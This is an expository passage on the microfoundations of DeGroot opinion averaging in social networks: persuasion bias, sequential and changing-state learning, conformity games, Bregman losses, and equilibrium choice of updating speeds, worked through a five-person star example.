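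D's best estimate also depends on the other assumptions. If people already had a shared belief about the state, it would get some weight. For example, if they all expected 50, and this belief was as precise as one signal, D's best estimate would be (50 + 55 + 60)/3 = 55 instead of 57.5. If the errors were not normal, an average might not be the best estimate. With five signals whose errors are equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, the midpoint between the highest and lowest signals has a variance more than a quarter below that of the plain average.

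### Where the argument stops

People have good reason to keep listening after the first round, since A can learn about B's signal only through the centre. But they have no such reason to keep the same weights. Golub and Jackson call the use of constant weights the model's "key behavioral assumption". The original weights would still be right if each opinion in round two were a new signal, independent of the others and as precise as that person's first signal.

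Both conditions fail in the star. After one round, the centre's opinion rests on five signals and A's on two, so the centre's is two and a half times as precise. The opinions also overlap, because all five opinions contain the centre's signal. The table shows what the centre would do in round two if it accounted for neither the difference in precision nor the overlap, for precision only, or for both.

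| What the centre takes into account | Weight on own opinion | Weight on each neighbour | New opinion | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (DeGroot rule) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 53 | 0.27σ² |
| Precision | 5/13 | 2/13 | 52.3 | 0.24σ² |
| Precision and overlap | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.20σ² |

Under the DeGroot rule, the centre thinks it is combining five new signals, which would give a variance of 0.2σ². The true variance is 36% higher. The middle row shows that persuasion bias alone does not produce the rule. Someone who counts repeated information as new, but remembers how much information they already have, gives their own opinion more weight over time. In the model in Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, a person's precision after the first round is the sum of the precisions they have heard. To get fixed weights, people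 must also forget that sum.

Repetition distorts influence even when everyone knows everyone's precision at the start. In that case, if links are also mutual, person j's influence weight is proportional to πⱼΠⱼ, their own precision times the total precision they hear. Suppose the centre's signal is twice as precise as each of the others. The centre should have a third of the influence, but it ends up with half.

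To keep believing that their neighbors' opinions are independent signals, people would also have to ignore how close together the opinions become. After five rounds, all the opinions in the star lie within 0.47 of each other. If they were five independent signals with a standard deviation of 8, which roughly matches the spread at the start, the chance of their being so close would be less than one in a million.

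### Why people might count repeats as new

DeMarzo and colleagues argue that adjusting correctly for repetition is too demanding, since people would have to remember the source of everything that shaped their opinions. They also argue that repetition persuades people in practice. A rational reader of a partisan newspaper expects it to argue for its own side. The reader should move towards that side only when the arguments are stronger than expected, and away from it when they are weaker, so on average the newspaper should not change the reader's opinion. If everyone read this way, advertisers and political campaigners would have little reason to repeat themselves. In a 2001 version of the paper, DeMarzo and colleagues call the cumulative effect of repeated exposure "pervasive".

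*A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000), an earlier paper, describes the mistake differently, as treating the people one listens to as a representative sample of everyone with valuable information. In the star, B would treat the centre as a typical member of the group.

Psychologists have since found a similar effect. In six experiments by Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), people took a familiar opinion to be widespread even when it was familiar only because one group member kept repeating it, and even when they knew there was only one speaker. Weaver and colleagues attribute this to how easily the opinion came to mind, not to conscious reasoning about repetition. Their subjects judged how many people held an opinion, not whether it was true. The explanation also counts against treating persuasion bias as a sensible way to save effort, because the subjects did not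 choose the shortcut.

DeMarzo and colleagues do allow people to become more attached to their own opinions over time. In their general version,

p(t) = (1 − λₜ)p(t−1) + λₜTp(t−1),

where λₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for everyone. A falling λₜ means that people pay less and less attention to others. This changes how fast the group agrees but not what it agrees on, because the influence weights satisfy s = sT and so no choice of λₜ alters them. In the star, if λₜ is 1/t, A and D are still 0.85 apart after 100 rounds, but the group is heading for 52.3 as before. If λₜ halves every round, starting from 1, people stop listening too soon to agree, and A and D stay 4.3 apart forever.

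This allowance makes the behaviour more believable but not more accurate. It also cannot reproduce what rational people would do, because in round two the centre should ignore everyone else's opinions, while A, B, C and D should ignore their own, and no common λₜ gives both.

### Opinions on many issues

People who keep the same weights use them on every subject they discuss. DeMarzo and colleagues predict from this that in the long run, people's opinions on all issues will line up along a single dimension, such as left to right.

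Suppose three people, X, Y and Z, stand in a line, so that Y hears both of the others and they hear only Y. Each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and to every opinion they hear. They discuss a new road and a higher minimum wage, and each person's support for each proposal is a number from 0 to 100.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, at the start | 20 | 90 | 40 |
| Road, after four rounds | 55.1 | 55.7 | 56.3 |
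| Minimum wage, at the start | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Minimum wage, after four rounds | 39.2 | 38.5 | 38.0 |

Y starts as the most extreme person on both issues, but after four rounds Y is in the middle on both, with X and Z on opposite sides. Any disagreement in this group is a mixture of two patterns. In the first, X and Z differ and Y is halfway between them. In the second, Y differs from both. Each round halves the first pattern, while it divides the second by six and reverses its sign. The first pattern therefore soon makes up nearly all the remaining disagreement, whatever the issue and the starting opinions. Someone who knows where X and Z stand on the road can then predict that Y will be between them on the minimum wage.

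In a society of separate groups, differences between the groups fade most slowly. While the groups were still far apart, a person's group would therefore predict their views on unrelated questions, much as party loyalty seems to predict opinions on both taxes and policing.

The prediction fails if several patterns of disagreement are tied for the slowest to fade. In the star, every difference among A, B, C and D halves in each round, so their disagreements shrink in proportion and need not line up across subjects. The prediction also fails if people trust different friends on different subjects.

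The evidence is mixed on whether opinions become one-dimensional, as the model predicts. Louis, Troumpounis and Tsakas (2023), in *Communication and the emergence of a unidimensional world*, confirmed the prediction in an experiment where people updated on a fixed network and always trusted the same neighbours. Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, used a large survey taken just before a French presidential election and found that political opinions were far from one-dimensional. This is evidence against fixed weights across all issues, but weaker evidence about whether people treat repeated information as new. Confirming the prediction would not show that people make this statistical mistake either, because averaging with fixed weights for another reason would produce the same pattern.

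### People who act once, in order

A related mistake leads to a different rule when people act one after another. *Network structure and naive sequential learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2020) studies a long line of people who each want to know which of two equally likely states is true. Each person has a private signal, sees the probabilities stated by some of the people before them, and then states their own. Because the penalty is the squared error, each person does best by stating the probability they believe.

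Dasaratha and He assume that each person wrongly believes everyone before them acted only on a private signal, and so treats every earlier choice as independent evidence. The log odds of a state are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other state's. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so each person adds the log odds of their own signal to those of every choice they see. If people also underestimate how precise some of their predecessors' signals are, they multiply those predecessors' log odds by a number below 1.

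This requires no knowledge of the network, or even of the order in which people acted. But it is a sum rather than an average, so each extra neighbour adds to the total. In the DeGroot rule the weights add up to 1, so an extra neighbour reduces the weight on the others. Dasaratha and He identify this difference as the source of the repeated counting.

Suppose everyone sees everyone before them. The second person counts the first signal once, the third counts it twice, the fourth four times, and the tenth 256 times. A person counts an earlier signal as many times as there are paths back to it. For people late in the line, the first signal makes up 1/2 of their total evidence, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The squares of these shares add up to 1/3, so the crowd's final verdict is as reliable as three independent signals, however many people take part. If a single signal points to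 the wrong state 16% of the time, the crowd becomes certain of the wrong state about 4% of the time. Rational people in the same position would eventually learn the truth, since each stated probability would reveal one more signal.

Adding links to the network makes this worse, whereas Dasaratha and He note that density has no effect on the accuracy of DeGroot learning in large networks. People in both models hold the same mistaken belief about where opinions come from, but its consequences differ. *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks* (Mueller-Frank and Neri, 2021) offers a normative foundation for treating other people's actions as if they rested only on private signals, in settings with two possible actions. Even if one accepts this foundation, it supports only the belief, and people must still forget how much information their own opinion already contains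 to get from that belief to a fixed average.

### A state that keeps changing

Fixed weights can arise among people who make no mistake at all, provided that the state does not stand still. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, the published version of the 2018 paper, let the state follow

θ(t) = ρθ(t−1) + ν(t),

where ρ is at most 1 in size and ν(t) is a new random change with variance 1. Students who want to know what wages to expect are in this position, because they learn from recent graduates about a labour market that has since moved. In every period a new person takes each place in the network, sees their neighbours' recent estimates, gets one new signal and reports an estimate under a squared penalty.

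The best weights depend only on the covariances of the errors in those estimates and in the new signal, not on the reported values. This period's error covariances determine everyone's best weights, and those weights determine next period's covariances. A stationary equilibrium is a set of covariances that stays the same from one period to the next when everyone uses their best weights, so the weights stay the same too.

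Dasaratha and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists. Nobody's error can be larger than that of their own signal, or smaller than it would be if they knew last period's state exactly, so the covariances stay within fixed limits. A continuous rule that maps such a set into itself must leave some point unchanged, and that point is an equilibrium. It is not known in general whether there can be more than one, though Dasaratha and colleagues found no such case in their calculations. Like the learners who use regression, people can find their weights from a record of their neighbours' past errors.

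If everyone in a very large group sees everyone, the state moves with ρ = 1, and each new signal has an error variance of 3.6, then in equilibrium people give one third of the weight to their own signal and two thirds to the group's last average. That average consists of one third of last period's state, two ninths of the state before that, four twenty-sevenths of the one before that, and so on. As an estimate of the current state, it has an error variance of 1 + 4/9 + 16/81 + … = 1.8. This is half the signal's error variance, so the average should get twice the signal's weight.

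These weights look like DeGroot's, but they would change if signals became better, because people would rely less on each other. In Dasaratha and colleagues' simulations, a person's influence is roughly proportional to their number of contacts, as in the DeGroot model, but it rises much faster with the quality of their information than it does in that model. In networks of 40 people, someone with a signal twice as precise as another's can have about six times as much influence, because others value recent, independent information.

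### Why rational averaging can still be inefficient

In the example, the average squared error is 1.2, but it would be 0.78 if people knew last period's state exactly. A very large group has enough signals to work out that state, but everyone mixes old and new information in the same proportions, so nobody can separate the two.

People with different signals can. Suppose some media outlets know the state as it was two periods ago, and also had their own signals last period. Outlets with good signals give half the weight to the new information and half to the old, and outlets with poor signals give it a quarter and three quarters. If the state rose from 100 to 108, the first group's estimates average 104 and the second group's 102. A reader who understands this calculates

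3 × 104 − 2 × 102 = 108.

People put negative weight on the less informed outlets, using their reports to subtract the old information from the others'. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that in large random networks where everyone hears enough people of at least two different signal qualities, an equilibrium exists in which the error about last period's state falls as fast as possible. Differences in network position are a poor substitute for differences in signal quality. Because differences in signal quality are useful, giving one person worse information can help everyone. If one member of the large group in the example got a useless signal, that person would report only old information. The others could subtract it, and their average squared error would fall from 1.2 to about 0.78, while the uninformed person's would fall to about 1.

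People who treat their neighbours' estimates as independent give them all positive weight. With non-negative weights, their error in estimating a changing state does not vanish however many neighbours they have, whereas simple averaging can bring a large group close to the truth when the state is fixed.

Even without such subtraction, people could do better by choosing their weights together than by each choosing alone. Independent information helps those who hear it later, but nobody takes that benefit into account. In the example, if everyone raised the weight on their own signal from 33% to 40%, the average squared error would fall from 1.2 to 1.14. But each person would then gain by cutting that weight to about 30% and relying on others for new information. Dasaratha and colleagues show that a similar joint improvement is possible at any equilibrium with only positive weights, as long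 as the network is strongly connected and someone has more than one neighbour.

The changing-state model therefore justifies constant weights, which persuasion bias could justify only by adding forgetfulness. But it justifies them for a rule that takes in a new signal every period, may use negative weights and never leads to lasting agreement. Removing the new signals does not justify the DeGroot rule. As signals get worse in the example, people rely more on each other. When they put 99% of the weight on the group's average, they are close to pure averaging, but their average squared error is about 50, so they know almost nothing about the state. Keeping the state fixed instead removes the reason for constant weights, because the value of a neighbour's opinion then depends on how long people have been talking.

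## Averaging as a way to reduce disagreement with neighbours

In the second round, the DeGroot rule moves the centre of the star from 50 to 53. People who only want an accurate estimate have no reason to make this move, but people who dislike disagreeing with their neighbours do. After the first round, A also holds 50, but B, C and D hold 52.5, 55 and 57.5, so the centre can reduce its overall disagreement by moving up.

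Suppose that in each round person i chooses an opinion z and pays the cost

Tᵢ₁(z − p₁)² + … + Tᵢₙ(z − pₙ)²,

where p₁, …, pₙ are last round's opinions. If m is the average of these opinions under person i's weights, the cost equals

(z − m)² + Tᵢ₁(p₁ − m)² + … + Tᵢₙ(pₙ − m)².

Only the first term depends on z, and it is zero when z = m. The DeGroot rule is therefore a best response, the choice that maximises a player's payoff given what the others do. For the centre in round two, staying at 50 gives a cost of 17.5 and moving to 53 gives a cost of 8.5. The algebra is the same as for the squared-error penalty, except that the weights are shares of attention instead of probabilities. Minimising this cost is also the goal that French's theory lacked, because the slope of the cost at any opinion is proportional to the sum of the pulls in his theory.

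### The cost of changing one's mind

The term for person i's own opinion needs a separate justification. In a pure matching game this term is always zero, because nobody can disagree with the opinion they are adopting. The self-weight then has no effect, and the star alternates forever, as it does whenever nobody gives weight to their own opinion. Davidson, Zino and colleagues (2026) note in *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas* that a positive self-weight amounts to playing a game against oneself, and that the payoff needs a small adjustment to avoid this.

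One such adjustment is to add a penalty for changing one's mind. Person i's penalty for moving from their last opinion pᵢ to z is Tᵢᵢ(z − pᵢ)². When A moves from 40 to 50, the penalty is 50 for the move and 50 for the remaining disagreement with the centre, 100 in total. Staying at 40 or going all the way to 60 would give a total of 200. *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Cheng and Mei, 2026) calls the weight people keep on their current opinion "inertia".

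A wish to agree with others doesn't imply inertia, though inertia is plausible because changing one's mind takes effort and can be embarrassing. The modeller adds a penalty for changing opinion and chooses its size to reproduce the self-weight in the rule.

### Holding on to a first opinion

People may also dislike moving away from the opinion they started with, however long ago that was. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, give person i the cost

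(z − pᵢ(0))² + wᵢ₁(z − p₁)² + … + wᵢₙ(z − pₙ)²,

where the sum runs over i's neighbours and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link to person j. The best response is

z = (pᵢ(0) + wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢₙpₙ)/(1 + wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₙ).

This is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Repeating it leads to the game's only Nash equilibrium. In the star, if every link has strength 1, the centre ends at 51.7 and A, B, C and D at 45.8, 48.3, 50.8 and 53.3. They never agree, because each would rather put up with some disagreement than give up their first opinion entirely.

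Bindel and colleagues compare the group's total cost at this equilibrium with the lowest total cost a planner could achieve by choosing everyone's opinions. The ratio of the first total to the second is the price of anarchy.

"How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?" gives an example in which three people stand in a line with first opinions 0, 1/2 and 1. In equilibrium the middle person stays at 1/2 and the outer two move halfway towards the middle, to 1/4 and 3/4. Each person's penalty, the sum of the squared distances from their own first opinion and from their neighbours' current opinions, is then 1/8, for a total of 3/8. A planner minimising the total would move the outer two to 1/3 and 2/3, which lowers it to 1/3. The outer two don't move far enough in equilibrium because they ignore the penalty their disagreement adds for the middle person.

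The ratio of 3/8 to 1/3 is 9/8, and Bindel and colleagues prove that no network of mutual links can do worse. They split the first opinions into separate patterns of disagreement, each with a number λ that is higher when stronger links connect the people who disagree. For a pattern of a given size, the equilibrium cost is proportional to λ(λ + 4)/(λ + 2)² and the planner's cost to λ/(λ + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

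1 + λ/(λ + 2)²,

which is largest at λ = 2, where it equals 9/8. The line of three is exactly this case. With very weak links hardly anyone compromises, and with very strong links nearly everyone does so fully, so the equilibrium and the planner's choice are close in both cases.

One-way links remove this limit. Suppose that 100 people with first opinion 0 all listen to a celebrity with first opinion 1, who listens to nobody. Each follower settles at 1/2 and has a disagreement of 1/2, for a total of 50. If the celebrity moved to 0, the total would be 1, but the celebrity has no reason to do so. If the celebrity listened to just one follower, the celebrity would settle at 2/3 and every follower at 1/3, and the total would fall to about 22.

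Bindel and colleagues also find unbounded ratios without large audiences, in branching trees where nobody has more than a fixed number of listeners. If everyone has as many listeners as people they listen to, and all links are equally strong, the ratio is at most one more than the largest number of listeners anyone has. In a one-way ring, the ratio approaches 2 as the ring grows.

### Every consensus is equally good

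The price of anarchy measures losses from disagreement and compromise, not accuracy. In the pure matching game, where people have no attachment to their first opinions, the true value doesn't affect anyone's payoff. If the true value is 50 and everyone in the star network says 1,000, each person's loss is zero, which is the best possible result.

In a strongly connected group, every consensus is an equilibrium, and there are no other equilibria, because if opinions differed, someone with the highest opinion would gain by lowering it. The payoffs therefore don't determine whether the star agrees on 52.3, 50 or 1,000, and the players have no reason to prefer one of these to another. The number they reach depends on where they started and how they adjusted.

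Adding a preference for accuracy doesn't justify the rule. Suppose that in round two the centre cares equally about the squared error of its report and about matching its neighbours. Its best estimate is 50 and the report that best matches its neighbours is 53, so it would report 51.5. The more it cares about accuracy, the further it departs from the DeGroot rule.

The function that people minimize in the Friedkin-Johnsen model includes their signals, but only as opinions they are attached to. A is still penalized for leaving 40 after learning that the average of all five signals is 50. Choosing the weight on one's first opinion to improve accuracy would give the model a different foundation.

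### Responding to opinions that are about to change

The DeGroot rule is a best response to the opinions the neighbours stated last round, although they are all about to change them. In an appendix on the game behind the rule, *Broken Detailed Balance and Non-equilibrium Dynamics in Noisy Social Learning Models* (Vaidya, Chotibut and Piliouras, 2019) describes people who follow it as myopic, caring only about the next period.

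We can see how much this matters by letting people in the star correctly anticipate each other's moves. Their costs are the same as before, including the cost of changing their minds, but each person now responds to the opinions their neighbours are about to adopt.

| Round | Centre, DeGroot | Centre, anticipating | A, DeGroot | A, anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 51.7 | 50 | 45.8 |
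| 2 | 53 | 50.3 | 50 | 48.1 |
| 3 | 52.1 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 49.1 |
| Long run | 52.3 | 50 | 52.3 | 50 |

People who anticipate each other agree on the plain average. To see why, note that person i's best response satisfies

zᵢ − pᵢ = the sum of (zⱼ − zᵢ) over i's neighbours j,

so that the distance a person moves equals the sum of the gaps that remain between them and their neighbours. A gap that pulls one person up pulls the other down by the same amount. All the moves therefore add up to zero, and the group's average stays at 50. The same holds in any connected network of mutual links where everyone gives equal weight to themselves and each neighbour. In these networks, well-connected people owe their extra influence under the DeGroot rule entirely to the fact that everyone responds to outdated opinions.

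So people who understood the matching game would use a different rule and reach a different agreement. That agreement would be more accurate, but only by luck, since they would agree on the plain average even if D's signal were worthless.

People who consider future costs have another reason to depart from the rule. The cost of changing one's mind grows with the square of the change, so moving 10 points in two equal steps instead of one halves the total cost. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, define an opinion game in which players may minimise the expected sum of their present and future costs, with less weight on later ones. The myopic choice is the special case where future costs have no weight.

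A defender can fairly reply that anticipating others correctly requires knowing the whole network and everyone's opinions, while responding to what people last said is easy. Game theorists often assume that people respond this way. But this defence depends on the rule's simplicity as well as on the wish to agree, and other simple rules exist.

### Many penalties lead to the same average

Even if we grant that people respond to last round's opinions, their averaging doesn't reveal what they want. Take any smooth function φ whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The Bregman divergence from x to z is

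D(x, z) = φ(x) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(x − z),

the height of the graph at x above the line that touches it at z. With φ(x) = x², this is (x − z)². With φ(x) = −log x, for positive numbers, it is x/z − log(x/z) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two opinions.

Suppose that person i pays the weighted sum of D(pⱼ, z) over the people they listen to. Compare the cost of choosing z with the cost of choosing the weighted average m. The terms φ(pⱼ) are the same in both and cancel, and the rest comes to

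φ(m) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(m − z) = D(m, z).

This is zero if z = m and positive otherwise, so the weighted average is the best response for every such φ.

The penalties still represent different preferences. If A hears 40 and 60 and weights them equally, A would choose 50 under both the squared penalty and the ratio penalty. But if A could only choose between 40 and 61, A would choose 40 under the squared penalty and 61 under the ratio penalty. The DeGroot rule describes only the case where people can choose any number, and there both penalties lead to the same choice.

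Statisticians know this large family of losses, the Bregman divergences, from forecasting. Minimising weighted disagreement with neighbours is the same problem as forecasting a quantity that equals neighbour j's opinion pⱼ with probability Tᵢⱼ, the weight on that neighbour. According to *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), the Bregman divergences are, under mild conditions, the only losses for which the mean is always the best forecast. *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) states a similar result for opinions with several components.

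*Functional Bregman Divergence and Bayesian Estimation of Distributions* extends the result to probability distributions, so it also applies to committee members who hold them. The family of Bregman divergences includes relative entropy, which measures how badly one distribution forecasts when another is correct. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that linear pooling, the weighted arithmetic average of people's probabilities, minimises the weighted sum of relative entropies when each person's distribution is treated as correct and the pool as the forecast.

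If the two roles are reversed, the best choice is the logarithmic pool, which behaves like a geometric mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with two equally weighted people who put the chance of an event at 0.1% and 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3%, and linear pooling gives about 25%. A committee that wants to stay close to its members' views would have to decide in which direction to measure closeness before it had a reason to average.

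Behaviour doesn't identify people's costs, so we can't use it to determine how much disagreement harms a group either. Suppose the middle person in the line of three minds everything ten times as much as the other two. All their costs scale equally, so their best response and the equilibrium opinions don't change. But the total cost is now 1.5, while the lowest a planner could achieve is about 0.46, so the ratio is 3.3 instead of 9/8.

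### Other penalties lead to other rules

Penalties outside the Bregman family give different answers. In *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019) set the penalty for a disagreement equal to its size raised to a power α. With α = 2, people take the weighted average. With α = 1, the plain distance, they take the weighted median, an opinion with at most half the weight below it and at most half above it. In an example by Cheng and Mei, someone hears the opinions 0, 0.4 and 1 with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.5 and the median is 0.4. With α = 4, the best response would be about 0.53.

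Mei and colleagues object that the squared penalty gives distant opinions the most influence. If D started at 5,000 instead of 55, the centre's average would jump from 50 to 1,039, while its median would stay at 50. They find no accepted psychological theory that favours a power above or below 1, so they choose 1 as the neutral case.

In the star, this choice prevents agreement. The centre moves to 50, the median of the five opinions. A hears only 40 and 50, with equal weight, so every opinion from 40 to 50 gives A the same total disagreement. Mei and colleagues assume that people in this position stay as close as possible to their current opinion, so A stays at 40. B, C and D don't move either, and opinions stop changing after one round.

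Cheng and Mei work out when a group is certain to agree if some of its members average and others use the median. The answer depends on which sets of people can hold out against everyone else. In such a set, anyone who averages gives all their attention to its members, and anyone who uses the median gives them at least half. The group agrees from every starting point if and only if any two of these sets share a member. If A and B use the median while the rest of the star averages, A and B each form such a set alone, so disagreement can last. If only A uses the median, the group always agrees, but on A's 40, because A never moves.

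Some evidence favours the median. Mei and colleagues used data from online experiments in which groups of six strangers estimated, for example, the number of dots in a picture, and saw each other's answers between rounds. The group's median predicted people's next answers with about half the typical error of the group's average. The comparison gave everyone equal weight, so it is stronger evidence against equal averaging than against averaging with personal weights. The participants were also trying to answer correctly, so the result is weak evidence about whether people dislike disagreement.

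Other motives change the rule too. *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents* (Wankhede, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) treats opinions about how much to spend, and what each person minimises includes a term that grows with the fourth power of the amount. Someone who would like to spend 2 and has a friend who says 4 would settle on 3 with equal weights. Adding a budget term of z⁴/16, where z is the amount they choose, to half the sum of the squared gaps brings them down to 2. Davidson and colleagues combine the matching game with a choice of whether to contribute to a public good, and assume that people dislike a mismatch between their actions and their opinions. Someone whose neighbours' average support for contributing is 0.8, but who does better by not contributing, would lower their support to 0.4 if they cared equally about matching their neighbours and being consistent.

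### Which rules a distance penalty can justify

Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2021), in *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation*, determine exactly which updating rules can come from a wish to hold opinions close to those of others. Their theorem covers rules with three properties.

1. If everyone already agrees, nobody changes their opinion.
2. If some opinions rise and none fall, nobody's new opinion falls.
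3. If every opinion shifts by the same amount, every new opinion shifts by that amount.

They prove that a rule has these properties if and only if it gives each person's unique best choice under some loss that depends only on the differences between their new opinion and everyone's previous opinions. The loss must be greater for departing from a unanimous group than for joining it, and lowering one's opinion must add more to the loss when the others' opinions are higher.

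Weighted averages, medians and trimmed means (which leave out the highest and lowest opinions) all qualify. The theorem excludes some familiar rules, such as averaging only with people whose opinions are within 10 points of one's own. Under this rule, someone at 50 who hears 55 moves to 52.5, but if the other opinion is 65 instead, they stay at 50. Raising the other person's opinion lowers their new one, which violates the second property.

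This answers the complaint that the DeGroot rule lacks a utility foundation. But if a very wide class of rules has such a foundation, having one does little to favour any of them. Averaging is the rule in this class that minimises squared differences from neighbours' opinions, and the wish to agree gives no reason to square the differences.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also interpret their rules as repeated estimation by people who don't know how the errors in the signals are distributed and so want to protect themselves against outliers. This interpretation makes the payoff depend on the state again, but it tends to favour medians and trimmed means, and repeated information is still a problem.

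### Conformity as a motive

The strongest reply to these objections is that people care about agreeing with others. *When group level is different from the population level* (2010) traces the idea to the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued that other people's disagreement causes an unpleasant sense of inconsistency, called dissonance. It also cites later research that found this effect in groups. For some questions, such as how to pronounce a word or which day to meet, agreement is all that matters. There is no state to estimate, so a group that agrees on the centre's preference wastes no information.

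Pressure to conform need not lead to averaging, as recent models show. In *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game* (2026), people hold one of two opinions, feel pressure to join the majority, and must make an effort to control how their opinion changes. Depending on how willing they are to make that effort, the population either divides evenly or comes to favour one side. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) studies a stigma on independent thinking that weakens as independent thinking becomes more common. The same society can then settle into a culture of either conformity or questioning, with an unstable threshold between them. A fixed penalty for independence reduces independent judgment but can't give rise to both cultures.

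Jiang and colleagues mix simulated people who follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with language models that read their neighbours' comments and reply in words. The starting positions come from 5,199 Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. Populations of language models end up less polarised than populations that follow the rule, but their price of anarchy is about five times as high. Half of the gap in the price of anarchy arises because the models move away from their own starting positions. However, the language models don't minimise the squared penalty that Jiang and colleagues use to calculate the price of anarchy, so the figure depends on the researchers' choice of penalty.

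A wish to conform also explains people's statements better than their beliefs. The centre of the star can say 53 to please its neighbours and still think 50 is the best estimate. If it had to bet its own money on the state, it should bet on 50.

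## Averaging as a rule chosen for its accuracy

People who only want an accurate estimate have no reason to average again in round two if they choose each opinion separately. But they may instead choose one rule for responding to other people's views, apply it to every question, and judge it by how accurate it makes them on average.

Banerjee and Compte (2020) turn this idea into a game in *Information Aggregation under (not so) Naive Learning*. Each person picks an updating rule from a small family and wants their long-run opinion to be as close as possible to the state. The paper's final version, *Consensus and Disagreement*, appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

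### The choice of a rule

In this game, person i updates by

pᵢ(t) = (1 − γᵢ)pᵢ(t−1) + γᵢ[mᵢpᵢ(0) + (1 − mᵢ)hᵢ(t−1)],

where hᵢ(t−1) is the weighted average of last round's opinions as person i hears it, possibly with an error. People choose two numbers. The speed γᵢ is how far they move in each round towards the value in square brackets, and mᵢ is the weight they keep on their first opinion. With mᵢ = 0 this is the DeGroot rule, with some extra weight on one's own last opinion if γᵢ is below 1. With mᵢ above 0 it is a Friedkin-Johnsen rule. People can't change how they divide their attention among their neighbours.

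Each person's loss is the average squared distance between their long-run opinion and the state over many questions, with new signals and new errors each time. In equilibrium, nobody can reduce their loss by choosing a different speed or weight, given the rules the others use.

### How speed changes influence

Suppose that everyone uses m = 0 and hears correctly. Let πᵢ be person i's influence weight when people adjust at different speeds, and sᵢ their influence weight when everyone adjusts fully. Influence weights must stay the same after a round of averaging, which here means

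πⱼ = (1 − γⱼ)πⱼ + π₁γ₁T₁ⱼ + … + πₙγₙTₙⱼ.

Subtracting (1 − γⱼ)πⱼ from both sides leaves πⱼγⱼ on the left. The products πᵢγᵢ therefore satisfy the equation s = sT, so they are proportional to the original influence weights, and

πᵢ is proportional to sᵢ/γᵢ.

People who adjust slowly gain influence because their first opinions keep affecting others for longer. Differences in speed can therefore change what a group agrees on, while DeMarzo and colleagues' common factor λₜ could not, because it slowed everyone equally.

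In the star, the centre's original influence weight is 5/13 and each other person's is 2/13. If the centre adjusts fully and the others adjust at speed 0.4, the ratio of the centre's influence to each other person's becomes 5 to 2/0.4, or 5 to 5, so everyone has an influence weight of 1/5. Each outer person then puts a weight of 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8 on their own opinion and 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 on the centre's.

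| Round | Centre, original star | Centre, repaired star | A, original star | A, repaired star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| 2 | 53 | 50 | 50 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 52.1 | 50 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| Long run | 52.3 | 50 | 52.3 | 50 |

In the repaired star, people agree on the efficient estimate, and the centre no longer moves away from 50 in round two. But the outer people learn more slowly. After one round, the variance of A's opinion is 0.68σ² instead of 0.5σ², and the differences among the outer people take 21 rounds instead of seven to shrink by 99%. This delay doesn't matter in the game, because only long-run opinions count.

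### Why people choose the DeGroot rule when they hear correctly

*Consensus and Disagreement* proves that, without errors, every equilibrium of the game uses the DeGroot rule and produces the efficient estimate. An example with two people whose signals are equally good shows why nobody keeps weight on their first opinion. If person 2 keeps a weight m₂, person 1's final opinion gives equal weight to both signals when person 1 keeps m₁ = m₂/(1 + m₂). If person 2 keeps 1/5, person 1 does best with 1/6. Person 2 then does best with 1/7, person 1 with 1/8, and so on towards zero.

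The proof for larger groups is by contradiction. It assumes that people keep some weight on their first opinions, so that their final opinions differ. Each person mixes their own signal with a blend of the others' signals in the best possible proportions. The average of their neighbours' opinions mixes the same signal and blend in worse proportions, so it has a higher variance. Everybody would then be more accurate than the least accurate of their neighbours, which is impossible for the least accurate person in the group.

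In the DeGroot equilibrium, every signal gets its efficient weight. Person i's speed changes the influence of their own signal, but not the proportions in which the others' signals are mixed. If that mixture is worse than it could be, person i does best to give their own signal more than its efficient weight. No one therefore chooses an influence weight below the efficient one, and people who are already at full speed may have more influence than they want. Since the actual weights and the efficient weights both add up to 1, and none of the actual weights is too low, none can be too high.

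People who each pursue their own accuracy therefore reach the best result for the group, partly because they all end up with the same opinion and so the same loss. In the matching game, by contrast, every consensus is equally good for the players.

### Finding the right speeds

This result doesn't justify the original star, where the agreed opinion has a variance of 0.243σ². A could reduce the variance to 0.234σ² by slowing to a speed of about 0.59. If B, C and D then chose their best speeds in turn, the variance would fall to 0.204σ², close to the minimum of 0.2σ².

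Como and colleagues study the same choice of speeds without errors. They prove in general that if people take turns in random order and each switches to their best speed, the group converges to efficient speeds with probability 1. Each person's speed is then proportional to their original influence weight times the variance of their signal. Only the ratios between speeds matter, so the star would also be efficient if the centre had a speed of 0.5 and the others 0.2.

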